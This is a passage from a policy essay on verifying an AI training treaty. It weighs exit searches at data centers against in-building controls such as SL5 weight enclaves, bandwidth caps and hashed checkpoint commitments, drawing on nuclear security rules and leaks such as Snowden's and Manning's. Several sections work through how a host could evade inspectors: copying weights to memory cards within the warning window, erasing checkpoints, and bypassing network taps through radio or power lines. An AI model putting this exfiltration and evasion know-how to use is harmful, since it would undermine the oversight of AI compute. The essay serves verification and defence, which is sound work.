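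The precedent is therefore good for technicians at sites like Microsoft's but weak for researchers, who are more likely to have access to the files. The cloud companies' published procedures don't include searching people as they leave a research office. Negotiators who want a precedent for checking everyone at the door, whatever their job, would have to look to nuclear and classified sites.

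## The case for searching: nuclear and classified sites

At some nuclear plants, guards search everyone who leaves, whatever their job. A US company that handles plutonium or highly enriched uranium above a set amount must search each person at least twice, in separate searches, before they leave the area that holds the material.

The reason is that a small amount matters. The strictest US civilian rules apply from 5,000 grams, counted as

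grams = U-235 + 2.5 × (U-233 + plutonium)

where U-235 and U-233 are the forms of uranium usable in a bomb, and U-235 counts only in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Two kilograms of plutonium reach the threshold. As metal, that is about 100 cubic centimetres, which fits in a coat pocket.

A thief can also take the material a little at a time. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at the Luch nuclear institute near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He kept each theft small enough to pass as normal processing loss. The police caught him by chance at a railway station while he was with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries.

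Supporters of exit searches can use the INF Treaty's reasoning about size, since a data drive is much closer in size to a lump of plutonium than to a missile stage.

### Who searches, and with what

The international standard is INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (2011), a set of IAEA recommendations. For the most sensitive material, it recommends that people, vehicles and packages be subject to search when they leave the inner area, and it suggests using instruments that detect nuclear material, metals and explosives. The recommendations don't bind states by themselves, but a US export rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires recipient countries to provide at least comparable protection.

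The US civilian rules are more specific. *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* (Code of Federal Regulations, text of July 2026) requires at least two armed guards at each control point of a "material access area" whenever the area is in use. Each person leaving must go through at least two searches for concealed nuclear material, though the second may be random if the area holds only alloyed or encapsulated material, which is harder to pocket. A team of at least two people must search all vehicles, packages, tools and rubbish. Nobody on the team may have authorized access to that area, so an insider can't clear his own parcel.

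If two searches each missed a fifth of smugglers, and the misses were independent, only one smuggler in 25 would get past both. In practice, a trick that beats the first search may well beat the second, especially if both rely on the same instrument. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, recommends using both a nuclear-material detector and a metal detector at the exit.

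The Department of Energy oversees nuclear weapons sites. Its security order, *Physical Protection Program* (2021), requires guards at the most sensitive areas to inspect people, vehicles and hand-carried items on exit, explicitly including briefcases, purses and lunch containers.

| Rule | What guards check at the exit | Who does it | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA recommendations, most sensitive material | People, vehicles and packages | Left to the state and the operator | Detectors for nuclear material, metals and explosives as an option |
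| US civilian rule, from 5,000 grams by the formula | Each person at least twice; all vehicles, packages, tools and waste | The operator's security staff; for goods, two people without access to the area | Nuclear-material and metal detectors, under NRC guidance |
| US civilian rule, moderate amounts | Vehicles and packages, at random | The operator | None prescribed |
| Department of Energy order, most sensitive areas | People, vehicles and hand-carried items | Trained staff next to armed guards | Metal detectors, X-ray machines and nuclear-material detectors |

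The civilian rules require stricter searches for larger amounts of nuclear material. For a moderate amount, such as one kilogram of plutonium, the Code of Federal Regulations requires only random searches of vehicles and packages, not searches of people. At research reactors with larger amounts, it requires each individual to be searched, but only once. Negotiators could similarly require stricter exit searches for larger suspected training runs.

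The Department of Energy also requires sites to guard against ways of avoiding a search. People who have been searched may not mix with people who haven't. Staff must close or monitor any route that bypasses the instruments, and the outer fence must deter insiders from getting something across it to collect later. Guards must inspect emergency fire crews on the way out or, if that is impossible, escort them and inspect them afterwards. Each of these problems would be worse at a data center, where someone could throw a drive over the fence or set off a fire alarm to send everyone out through every door at once.

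An operator may not tell its employees or contractors that an NRC safeguards inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. Under Part X, by contrast, the host gets at least 12 hours' warning. The civilian rule would be especially useful to treaty inspectors.

The American rules may soon change. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive physical security rules with performance-based ones, which set a result and leave more of the method to the operator. The agency's announcement, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, describes the existing requirements as decades old. The rule requiring two searches per person is prescriptive, so it could be changed or dropped, and negotiators would need to check that it is still in force before citing it.

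A more basic limit of the nuclear precedent is that all these searches protect a state or an operator from thieves. The IAEA inspectors who check whether the state itself is diverting material rely mainly on material accounts, seals and cameras. An AI treaty that put international inspectors in charge of searching staff would combine two jobs that the nuclear field gives to different people, and nuclear practice offers little experience of doing that.

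### A drive gives off no signal

Nuclear exit searches also have a technical advantage. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons, and highly enriched uranium emits weaker gamma rays. A doorway detector can pick these up as people walk through, without anyone opening a bag or touching a coat.

A thief can block much of the radiation from plutonium with lead or another heavy metal, so guards use a metal detector, which can pick up the shielding, as well as a detector for nuclear material. The Department of Energy's order requires the two to be used together, and gives the example of placing the metal detector first.

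At a nuclear site, a thief who shields stolen material from the radiation detector can be caught because the metal detector picks up the shielding. This doesn't work for data drives, which emit no radiation and so need no shielding. The metal detector has to pick out the drive itself, a very small object among belts, keys and shoes. An alarm is also weaker evidence of theft, because many people carry memory cards for innocent reasons, while nobody has an innocent reason to carry plutonium home.

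The civilian rules require a nuclear operator to track the identity, quantity, location and movement of its material, so a theft that gets past the guards should eventually show up as a shortfall, although Smirnov's did not. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

The nuclear rules are therefore a good precedent for letting guards search everyone when the amount of material that fits in a pocket could do serious harm, but they are only weak evidence that such a search would find a data drive.

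### Classified sites search less

Sites that handle classified information are the better comparison, since they also protect data. Their staff accept searches and limits on devices as a condition of the job. US facilities for handling intelligence generally ban personal phones, smartwatches and other devices, which staff leave in lockers outside the door. Guards may check bags at random. Custodians number removable disks and drives and enter them in a register, and administrators disable USB ports and disc burners on computers that don't need them.

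But such sites rarely search everyone. The Department of Energy's order requires inspections at the areas that hold the most dangerous nuclear material. At "limited areas", which include places where people work with classified documents, a local security official decides whether to have a screening program. Where one exists, guards must inspect people, vehicles and hand-carried items to deter and detect the removal of classified matter, but the inspections may be random.

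In a limited area, the order requires a barrier or an alarm on an opening in a wall only if the opening is larger than 619 square centimetres and more than about 15 centimetres across at its narrowest point. This standard is meant for things larger than a memory card, which would fit through a far smaller gap.

The rules for private contractors have been milder still. Under the 2006 edition of the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, which governs companies that hold classified material, the personal effects of people leaving were subject to inspection, which could be done by random sampling. But the manual did not require guards to inspect wallets, change purses, clothing or cosmetic cases, which are obvious places to hide a memory card. The manual has since become a federal regulation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to rely on it for classified information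 at the sites it licenses.

The US government searches everyone near plutonium but only some of the people near its secrets. Scale is probably part of the reason, because around four million people held or were eligible for a security clearance in 2017. The government also vets these people and can prosecute them, and no available instrument detects a drive the way a portal monitor detects plutonium.

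Opponents of exit searches can point out that the US government, which perhaps has the most to lose from data being carried out of its buildings, has not made universal searches its standard defence. Supporters can answer that a few sites do search everyone. Where a building holds both classified papers and plutonium, Department of Energy guards must check everyone for both every day, and work continues despite the checks. This is probably the closest existing practice to searching all staff for data, although the department's order sets detection thresholds for nuclear material and none for drives.

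### Three losses at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons. It reported losing classified media or documents in 2000, 2004 and 2006, though in one case nothing had been lost.

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached, staff securing a vault found that two hard drives were missing. Each was about the size of a pack of cards and held weapons data for a team that responds to nuclear emergencies. The laboratory took about three weeks to tell the Department of Energy. On 16 June searchers found the drives behind a photocopier, in an area they had already searched. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, and nobody established how the drives got there. People with regular access to the vault did not have to sign the drives out, so there was no record of who had taken them. An exit search played no part in the discovery, and it isn't clear that the drives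 ever left the site.

The second case began with an inventory on 7 July 2004, in which two computer disks with classified data appeared to be missing. On 16 July, after a laser had also injured a student's eye, the laboratory's director stopped nearly all work. Some activities did not resume until early 2005. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had created barcodes for them and entered the barcodes in the register.

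The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2005 that the total cost was uncertain. The laboratory estimated about $120 million, and the federal agency overseeing it estimated up to $370 million. The disks didn't exist, so an exit search could not have found them. The case is still a warning for inspectors who find ten drives missing from a data center's inventory, because those drives may never have existed either, and an innocent host would then have no way to produce them.

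In October 2006, police answering an unrelated call at a trailer home found classified material from Los Alamos National Laboratory, on paper and on a USB drive. A 22-year-old archivist, who scanned old documents for a subcontractor, had taken it home, she said, to catch up on work. She had carried hundreds of pages past whatever checks there were at the exit, and the loss was discovered only because of the police call. She later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the laboratory had left open computer ports that it should have disabled, and had applied security policy inconsistently or not at all.

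### Manning, Snowden and Martin

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. Between late 2009 and May 2010 she copied more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and gave them to the publisher WikiLeaks. She burned files onto rewritable CDs, labelling at least one as a Lady Gaga album, and took them back to her living quarters. She then moved files to a memory card, which she carried to the United States on leave.

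The Defense Department had banned USB flash drives in 2008 after a computer worm spread through them, but analysts still used CDs to move files between networks. Witnesses in Manning's case described a secure room where soldiers kept music and films, so another disc drew no attention. No search stopped her on the way out. She revealed what she had done in an online chat with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who reported her. The department responded mainly by restricting its computers rather than by searching staff. By March 2011, Pentagon officials told the Senate, it had disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of the computers on its secret network.

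Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii for contractors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He left for Hong Kong in May 2013 with a large number of classified documents. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee put the total at about 1.5 million, though that figure is disputed and journalists received far fewer. In his 2019 memoir, Snowden writes that he copied files onto tiny memory cards and hid them in places such as under a coloured square of a Rubik's Cube. He had also given cubes to colleagues, so that guards were used to seeing them.

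The NSA relied on occasional checks at its exits instead of searching everyone thoroughly. None of the checks found the cards, and the public learned of the loss when newspapers began printing the documents in June. The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the NSA's reforms in 2016 and found that the agency still did not consistently lock its server racks.

Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took the most material by volume. FBI agents searching his Maryland home in August 2016 found papers and digital media in the house, a shed and his car. Prosecutors put the digital material at 50 terabytes, not all of it classified, and said that he had been taking material for about 20 years. Random checks at the exits never stopped him. The FBI got a warrant because of odd Twitter messages, which the Russian security company Kaspersky had reportedly passed on to the NSA. Martin pleaded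 guilty in 2019 and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had given any of the material to anyone.

### Teixeira and the order to detect devices

Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist with the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began sharing classified intelligence on the chat platform Discord in 2022. At first he typed out what he had read. Later he took printed documents home and photographed them. The leak became public in April 2023, when the pictures spread to larger platforms, and the FBI arrested him within days.

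That December, the Air Force's inspector general reported that some of Teixeira's superiors had known of his suspicious behaviour and failed to report it fully. Staff on the night shift could print large amounts of material without supervision. As in the other cases, no search at the door stopped him.

On 30 June 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a set of reforms, one of which required the department's components to "program for" electronic-device detection in all their rooms for sensitive intelligence and special access programs by 30 September 2024. In Pentagon usage, to program for something is to put it into spending plans. The deadline has passed, but because it applied to budgeting, the order doesn't establish that the detectors are installed in 2026 or that the department now screens everyone for devices.

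The order is also a poor match for the leak that prompted it, because Teixeira carried out paper, which a device detector would not have found. Like radiation portals, many of these systems detect only what an object emits. They pick up the radio signals of phones, watches and headphones, but would miss a drive without a radio.

### What these cases can and cannot prove

It is tempting to conclude that exit searches don't work, since none of them caught Manning, Snowden, Martin, Teixeira or the archivist. But these cases are famous because security failed. The success rate of a search is

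success rate = stopped ÷ (stopped + missed)

and the list contains only some of the misses. It leaves out everyone whom a guard stopped with a disk in her bag, which would usually end in a disciplinary file and not in a newspaper. It also leaves out the thieves whom nobody has ever discovered. The first omission makes searches look worse than they are, and the second makes them look better. Without both numbers, the success rate could be almost anything.

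Most of these people also never faced the kind of search that nuclear plants use. At best they faced random checks, and the odds of those depend heavily on the number of trips. If guards check a share q of the people leaving, the chance that they check someone at least once in k trips is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 5%, the chance of at least one check is 5% for one trip, 64% for 20 trips and over 99% for 100. Even at 1%, someone who carried material out on 300 days would have a 95% chance of being checked at least once. Martin may have made fewer trips or been lucky, but it is at least as likely that a guard looked in his bag at some point and saw nothing odd.

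Random checks work best against someone who steals a little at a time, so they are poorly suited to a treaty, where a host that wants to save a model may need only one trip. Searching people on a random 5% of trips would miss that one 19 times out of 20, even if the guard recognised every drive. Inspectors who wanted good odds of catching it would have to search everyone, as nuclear plants do.

The way these losses came to light is also discouraging. Manning confided in a stranger, Snowden went to the press, Teixeira showed off to friends, and police came to the archivist's home. A host smuggling out a banned model would try to avoid any such exposure. Inspectors also can't wait for someone to make a mistake, because Part X limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

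Supporters of searching reasonably reply that its main purpose is deterrence. Someone who considers taking a drive home, sees the guards and leaves it on the desk will never appear in a list of leaks or arrests. The known cases offer a little support for this. Snowden used tiny cards and decoy cubes because he expected guards to look, and it seems likely that others with less nerve gave up. Nobody can say how many, and there would be the same lack of records if the guards had deterred no one.

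A host has nothing to fear from its own guards, but international inspectors might deter it from smuggling out a banned model, because finding one on a technician's drive would come close to proving the violation. Even a modest chance of discovery could be enough, but only if the host has no safer way to get the data out.

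## The case for controlling data inside the building

A host usually has safer ways to get a banned model out of the building than having staff carry it past a guard on a drive. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, so it takes up 200 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second network line can carry that in under three minutes. A nightly backup to a second site may have copied it out even earlier.

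Supporters of the third view conclude that inspectors should focus on where the host stores and processes data. A gate search may start as late as 48 hours after the warning, and it covers only what people carry.

The host may not need to move any drives. It can leave an encrypted drive in its slot and keep the key somewhere else, instead of deleting the key to erase the drive. A well-encrypted model looks like random data, so the host can claim that it is a customer's backup, and inspectors could take hold of the drive without learning anything from it.

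| What the host does | What a gate search could achieve | What controls inside could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sends someone out with a drive after inspectors arrive | Find the drive | Stop anyone copying the model onto a drive |
| Sends someone out with a drive before they arrive | Nothing | The same, if the controls were already running |
| Sends the model over a network | Nothing | Slow the transfer to days or weeks, and record it |
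| Erases the model | Nothing | Show that a recorded file is missing |
| Leaves the model on the servers in encrypted form | Nothing | Oblige the host to produce the readable file |
| Trains the model at a secret site | Nothing, unless inspectors find the site | Nothing |

### The SL5 standard

The most detailed plan for such controls, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was designed for defence against spies, not for a treaty. It describes how an AI company could protect its models from the most capable foreign states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report for a site that could plausibly withstand an operation by about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028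 or 2029.

In this design, most research takes place on an outer network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which contain the model weights and the machines that work with them directly, for instance to train or run the model. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves may not connect to each other directly over a network.

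Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is physical, so it should hold even if an intruder gets past the other defences and nobody notices. The time needed to send out a model is

t = S / B

where S is the size of the model and B the maximum rate. At one megabit per second, the 200-gigabyte model would take about 18 days. In 48 hours, only about a tenth of it would get out. To hold the model back for a year, the cap would have to be about 50 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem.

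Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact threshold open and note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the results the enclave must send out. Small files will always get through. A 100-megabyte training log, for example, would take only 13 minutes to send at one megabit per second. Such leaks are less serious because a violator wants to save the model and would willingly lose the log.

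The standard also allows only staff with the highest of five vetting levels to enter the protected areas without an escort, and it requires two of them to be present at all times. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, including phones. People enter through a small room with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

Controlling data inside the building is attractive for a treaty because operators have their own reasons to build sites that do this. An enclave that keeps a foreign spy from stealing a model also makes it harder for a few employees to take a copy home.

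### When drives become the approved route

Under the standard, any transfer too large for the bandwidth-capped line must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which several sites train a model together and exchange their updates once a day on such media. Someone would then have permission to leave each building every day with a drive full of model data, so a guard who found the drive would have no reason to be suspicious.

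A site that moves data between enclaves on drives needs a register of those drives. The register could record each drive's serial number, a hash of its encrypted contents, who approved the transfer, the destination, and the times of departure and arrival. Inspectors could then check whether everything that left one enclave reached another. Large operators already keep inventories of their drives, but they would have to start recording the contents. A drive that somebody loaded in secret wouldn't appear in the register, so the site would also have to restrict copying to a few monitored machines and disable the ports on all the others.

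The draft standard doesn't require a register of this kind, only "appropriate physical safeguards" when media travel between enclaves. It doesn't require exit searches either. It calls for interlocking doors at exits as well as entrances, but these control who goes through, not what they carry. The standard adapts controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, including the one for interlocking doors but not PE-3(2), the one for exit checks.

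The draft deals only with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. An operator could start checking bags within a week, so the omission of searches does not mean they are useless. The complete standard will also build on existing government frameworks, including the rules for US intelligence facilities, which already allow guards to check bags at random.

### Records that the host cannot take back

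On its own, SL5 protects the operator but gives inspectors very little information. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site manager certifies that the site meets the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. Inspectors need evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, because a company that wanted to get its own model out could remove the cap, unlock the ports and still certify the site.

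*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for two rival states, which it calls the prover (here, the host) and the verifier (here, the inspectorate). Its central idea is a commitment, in which the host gives the inspectorate a hash of some data but keeps the data itself. If the inspectorate later asks for the data, the host can't substitute something else, because the hashes would not match.

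The system works in four steps:

1. Network taps, which are devices that copy passing traffic, sit on the links into and out of a group of AI servers and hash what goes through.
2. The hashes go to both sides, while the host stores the readable data or keeps the means to reproduce it.
3. The inspectorate later picks some of the hashes, and the host must feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own building.
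4. Those computers repeat the original computation, compare the results and release only a short verdict.

Cankaya wants at least three sets of these computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A verdict can leave the room only if all the sets agree.

The inspectorate can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. With 300 random checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of exposing a host that falsifies 1% of its records. If the host falsifies only 0.1%, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers don't depend on the size of the site. Suppose a site uses all its chips for a banned job that lasts 28 hours. The job takes up 3.9% of the chip time in a 30-day month, so 76 random checks of that month's chip time would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding it. If they sampled a whole year at once, they would need about 940 checks.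 Both figures assume that inspectors recognise the job whenever they check chip time spent on it.

A host could try to bypass the taps, for instance by sending data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya therefore adds sensors for radio and sound, and filters on the power supply. These are meant to keep any hidden channel below a few kilobits per second, since blocking it completely would be much harder.

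Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler control for sites that are supposed to run models but not train them. It resembles the SL5 cap but has a different purpose. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection would be enough for the text a model produces, but not for the updates chips exchange when many groups train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor it, but they wouldn't have to see any code.

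### How a missing checkpoint would show up

One treaty rule that Cankaya considers would require developers to commit every checkpoint to an independent body. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100 chips has permission for a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes about 14 hours. The servers save a checkpoint every two hours, and a tap on the link to the storage system sends the inspectorate a hash of each one. After seven checkpoints, the host declares the run over. The hashes keep arriving every two hours until there are 28, and the host labels the last 21 as routine backups. In fact the run has lasted 56 hours and used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

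When the host hears that an inspection is coming, a technician takes the final checkpoint home on a drive and her colleagues erase checkpoints 8 to 28. The inspectors then ask for checkpoint 20. If the host had kept it, they could have repeated the training from checkpoint 19 and confirmed that the run had continued. If the host offers a genuine backup instead, the hash doesn't match. If it offers nothing, it fails the challenge outright under Cankaya's rules.

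Nobody has searched the technician, and the drive could be in another country by now. The inspectors couldn't tell from the gap alone how much training took place, but if power readings showed 10,000 busy chips for another 42 hours, few people would believe the claim about backups.

The host could avoid the gap by keeping all 28 checkpoints and sending out a copy, but then the inspectors could still examine the originals. The host can save its model either way, but it can't both erase the evidence and pass the check.

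All this depends on the tap computing the hashes, because a host that computed them itself would submit the first seven and omit the rest. The tap's job is also harder than the example suggests. Cankaya's simplest taps hash groups of network packets without identifying which file they belong to, so one checkpoint would correspond to a long series of hashes, and the host would have to supply a list that matches hashes to files. Training also produces far more traffic between chips and storage than running a model does. Cankaya suspects that taps on those links could record only random samples, and lists their feasibility as an open question.

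Files also disappear for innocent reasons. Cankaya notes that inspectors can't tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. The treaty will soon collapse if they treat every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safe. Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its typical faults, and agreeing beforehand on the steps of an investigation. A treaty could also require the host to keep two copies of each checkpoint on separate machines, which would make a disk failure a much weaker excuse.

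Committed records have one advantage over the barcodes at Los Alamos, which led investigators to look for disks that had never existed. A working tap produces a hash only when data has passed through it.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

The main objection to the third view is that someone has to install all this before the violation, and both sides have to trust it. The host will worry that the inspectorate is using its tap to steal the host's weights, and the inspectorate will worry that the host has tampered with the tap.

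Past experience gives some support to both worries. According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design in the working draft is therefore meant to avoid shared electronics. Each side uses its own processors, and both receive the same signal through a fibre splitter. In its simplest form, the splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. The host also recomputes every hash that leaves the building, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.

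This answer is sensible in theory, but much of it has not been built yet. Cankaya presents the draft as a set of claims for experts to correct. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent verification that relies on chips, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024 also needed years of development.

The secure sites are at a similar stage. The SL5 team is building mock data centers with AI companies, according to MATS, a research program that lists one of the team's engineers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that companies could build today with proven technology, including one-way data links and restricted physical access. But these sites are for running finished models, while a treaty on training needs controls where training happens.

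Ordinary AI data centers are further behind. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that the sites now being built in the United States are not on track to be secure against advanced states. Some weights are also kept outside data centers, where an enclave can't do much to protect them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting models, the speaker says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this will probably become less common.

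Controls inside the building also need people to guard them. Cankaya doesn't expect seals or cameras alone to stop a state from tampering with the equipment, and so assumes continuous monitoring of who enters or leaves and which devices they touch. Under the third view, inspectors would still stand at the doors, but mainly to protect the taps.

### Sites that nobody has declared

The objection is harder to answer for secret sites. Baker and colleagues distinguish declared uses of computing power, which a state reports, from undeclared ones. Undeclared use can take place in a known data center, where inspectors can look for chip time that the records don't explain, or in a hidden one, where there are no taps, caps or committed records. Better controls at declared sites give a violator more reason to use a hidden one.

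Scher and Thiergart reply that verifiers should track chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and keep track of them afterwards. If chips go missing, the inspectorate knows something is wrong even if it doesn't know where to look. Scher and Thiergart also expect this to work better than searching for buildings when violators spread a training run over many small, hard-to-spot sites. The whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work that Baker and colleagues propose could also reveal a hidden site, and they don't require verification equipment inside it, although whistleblowing depends on how loyal the staff are.

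The reply is good, but it depends on counting chips very accurately. Suppose a country has 50,000 H100 chips and the inspectorate can account for 99% of them. The other 500 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. Chips sold before tracking began would be even harder to count.

If an intelligence agency found a hidden site and its government requested an inspection, the inspectors would have no earlier hashes to compare files against, so they could not tell whether any had been erased. The host would also get the longest warning that Part X allows, because the site is undeclared. The third view therefore relies on controls that are missing at the sites where a violator would most like to work.

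But the inspectors may not need the files to prove a violation. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an undeclared hall with 500 H100s is a violation in itself. To hide it, the host would have to truck the servers out, and inspectors at the gate may search those trucks. If the trucks left before the inspectors arrived, the host would still have to explain the empty racks, cooling pipes and power lines.

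If someone has driven away with the weights, finding the hall would let the inspectors prove that the state broke the treaty, but the state would still have the model it broke the treaty to get.

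## Whether the evidence fits in a pocket and can be copied in time

Whether a technician could leave with the weights depends on the file's size and how fast she can copy it to a drive. Both are easy to estimate because developers publish the file sizes of their open models and manufacturers publish drive capacities and speeds.

### The size of the weights

The size of a model follows from a short formula:

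file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is a single weight. Developers commonly use two bytes for each parameter during training. They often publish the finished model at one byte or half a byte per parameter, which shrinks the file but makes the weights somewhat less precise.

Mistral Large 4, for example, is a model from the French company Mistral AI that anyone has been able to download since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up 2.1 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each, 1.05 TB at one byte, and 525 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte.

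The real files are close to these figures. The official one-byte version is just over 1 TB and the half-byte version is about 610 GB, according to *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. The half-byte version is larger than the formula predicts partly because the format stores a scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the total to about 590 GB. The other 20 GB or so is probably there because Mistral left some parts of the model at higher precision.

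Other developers' files also fit the formula. Willison (2026), in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, a programmer's running notes on new models, gives two sizes for Hy3, a 295-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent. The full version is 598 GB and the one-byte version is 300 GB, close to the 590 GB and 295 GB the formula predicts. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, is closer in size to Mistral's model. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put Kimi K2's files at 958.52 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter.

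Parameter counts are growing faster than file sizes. Tencent's Hy4 has 770 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, yet Willison lists both at 1.56 TB, because Kimi K3's developer published it at little more than half a byte per parameter. A developer quoted by Willison (2025) reported that Kimi K2 Thinking runs at half a byte per parameter with no loss in quality, because its makers had trained it for that format. A host that expected to smuggle a model out could also train it for a compact format from the start.

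Harsher compression is riskier. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* copies of Mistral's model as small as 233 GB, but nobody has published a measurement of what they lose. A compressed copy would also have a different hash from the original. To compare a copy found on a drive with a recorded checkpoint, inspectors would need the checkpoint itself so they could compress it in the same way.

File size is also a poor guide to how much computation went into training a model. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for each token, and training computation depends on those. By the usual rule of thumb, such a model would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after training on about 3.2 trillion tokens. A model with only 52 billion parameters, all used for every token, would pass the limit after the same number of tokens, but its file would be a twentieth of the size.

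Small models have also become very capable. Willison noted that in August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, on a widely used index of AI ability. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 54 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card.

### Checkpoints and logs

A checkpoint that lets the host resume training is much larger than the finished weights. It also holds data from the optimizer, the part of the training software that adjusts the weights. With Adam, the most common optimizer, a typical setup stores:

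- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of it
- 8 bytes for two running averages that guide the next adjustment

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14.7 TB for a model the size of Mistral Large 4. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience project trained in 2022, provides a check. The formula gives about 2.5 TB for BLOOM, and BigScience's figure for a full checkpoint is 2.3 TB. Other optimizers need less. Muon, which the makers of Kimi K2 used, keeps one running average instead of two, so the total would fall to 10 bytes per parameter, or 10.5 TB.

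The host doesn't need the optimizer data to run the model, so it can leave that data off the drive. It would have good reason to, because developers rarely publish optimizer data with their models. If inspectors found it on a drive, the host would struggle to claim that an employee had simply downloaded someone else's work.

Training logs are small enough to carry in a pocket. BigScience published the log of BLOOM's training, a run of about 95,000 steps. At roughly 400 characters per step, the main record would come to about 38 megabytes, less than many phone videos. More detailed hardware records are larger but still portable. If each of 10,000 chips produced a 20-byte reading every ten seconds during a 28-hour run, the total would be about 2 gigabytes.

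### What fits on which drive

The products below were all on sale by 2025, so a host in 2026 could have them or something better.

| Medium | Capacity | Write speed in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| microSD card with a V30 mark | up to 2 TB | at least 30 MB per second |
| USB stick (Kingston DataTraveler Max) | up to 1 TB | up to 900 MB per second |
| Fast portable drive (Samsung T9) | up to 4 TB | up to 2,000 MB per second |
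| Large portable drive (Samsung T5 EVO) | up to 8 TB | up to 460 MB per second |

Only the card's speed is a guaranteed minimum. The other speeds are peaks, and a drive may slow considerably once it fills its fast internal buffer. A cautious assumption for copying a large file to a good portable drive is 200 MB per second.

The copying time is the size divided by the speed:

t = S / v

Copying the 2.1 TB two-byte version of Mistral Large 4 at 200 MB per second takes 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours.

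| What the host copies | Size | Smallest media that hold it | At 30 MB/s | At 200 MB/s | At 2,000 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | 38 MB | Any card or stick | 1 second | Under a second | Under a second |
| Model with 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | One 64 GB card | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Mistral Large 4, half-byte version | 610 GB | One 1 TB card | 5.6 hours | 51 minutes | 5 minutes |
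| Mistral Large 4, one byte | 1.05 TB | One 2 TB card | 9.7 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, two bytes | 2.1 TB | Two 2 TB cards | 19 hours | 2.9 hours | 18 minutes |
| Same model with optimizer data | 14.7 TB | Eight 2 TB cards | 5.7 days | 20 hours | 2 hours |

Under the Part X timetable, up to 48 hours can pass before inspectors start watching the gate. Every version of the weights in the table can be copied in that time, even at the slowest speed. Copying the full checkpoint at 30 MB per second would take longer, but the host can write to eight cards at once, which cuts the time to about 17 hours. Each card is about the size of a fingernail, and all eight together weigh around two grams.

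Turning the formula round gives the speed at which copying would take longer than the warning:

v = S / T

where T is the time before the searches begin. For 2.1 TB and 48 hours, v is about 12 MB per second. For the half-byte version it is about 3.5 MB per second. Controls inside the building would have to hold the host below these speeds, across all its drives together, before a search at the gate had much chance of finding the model still on site.

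### What would slow the copying

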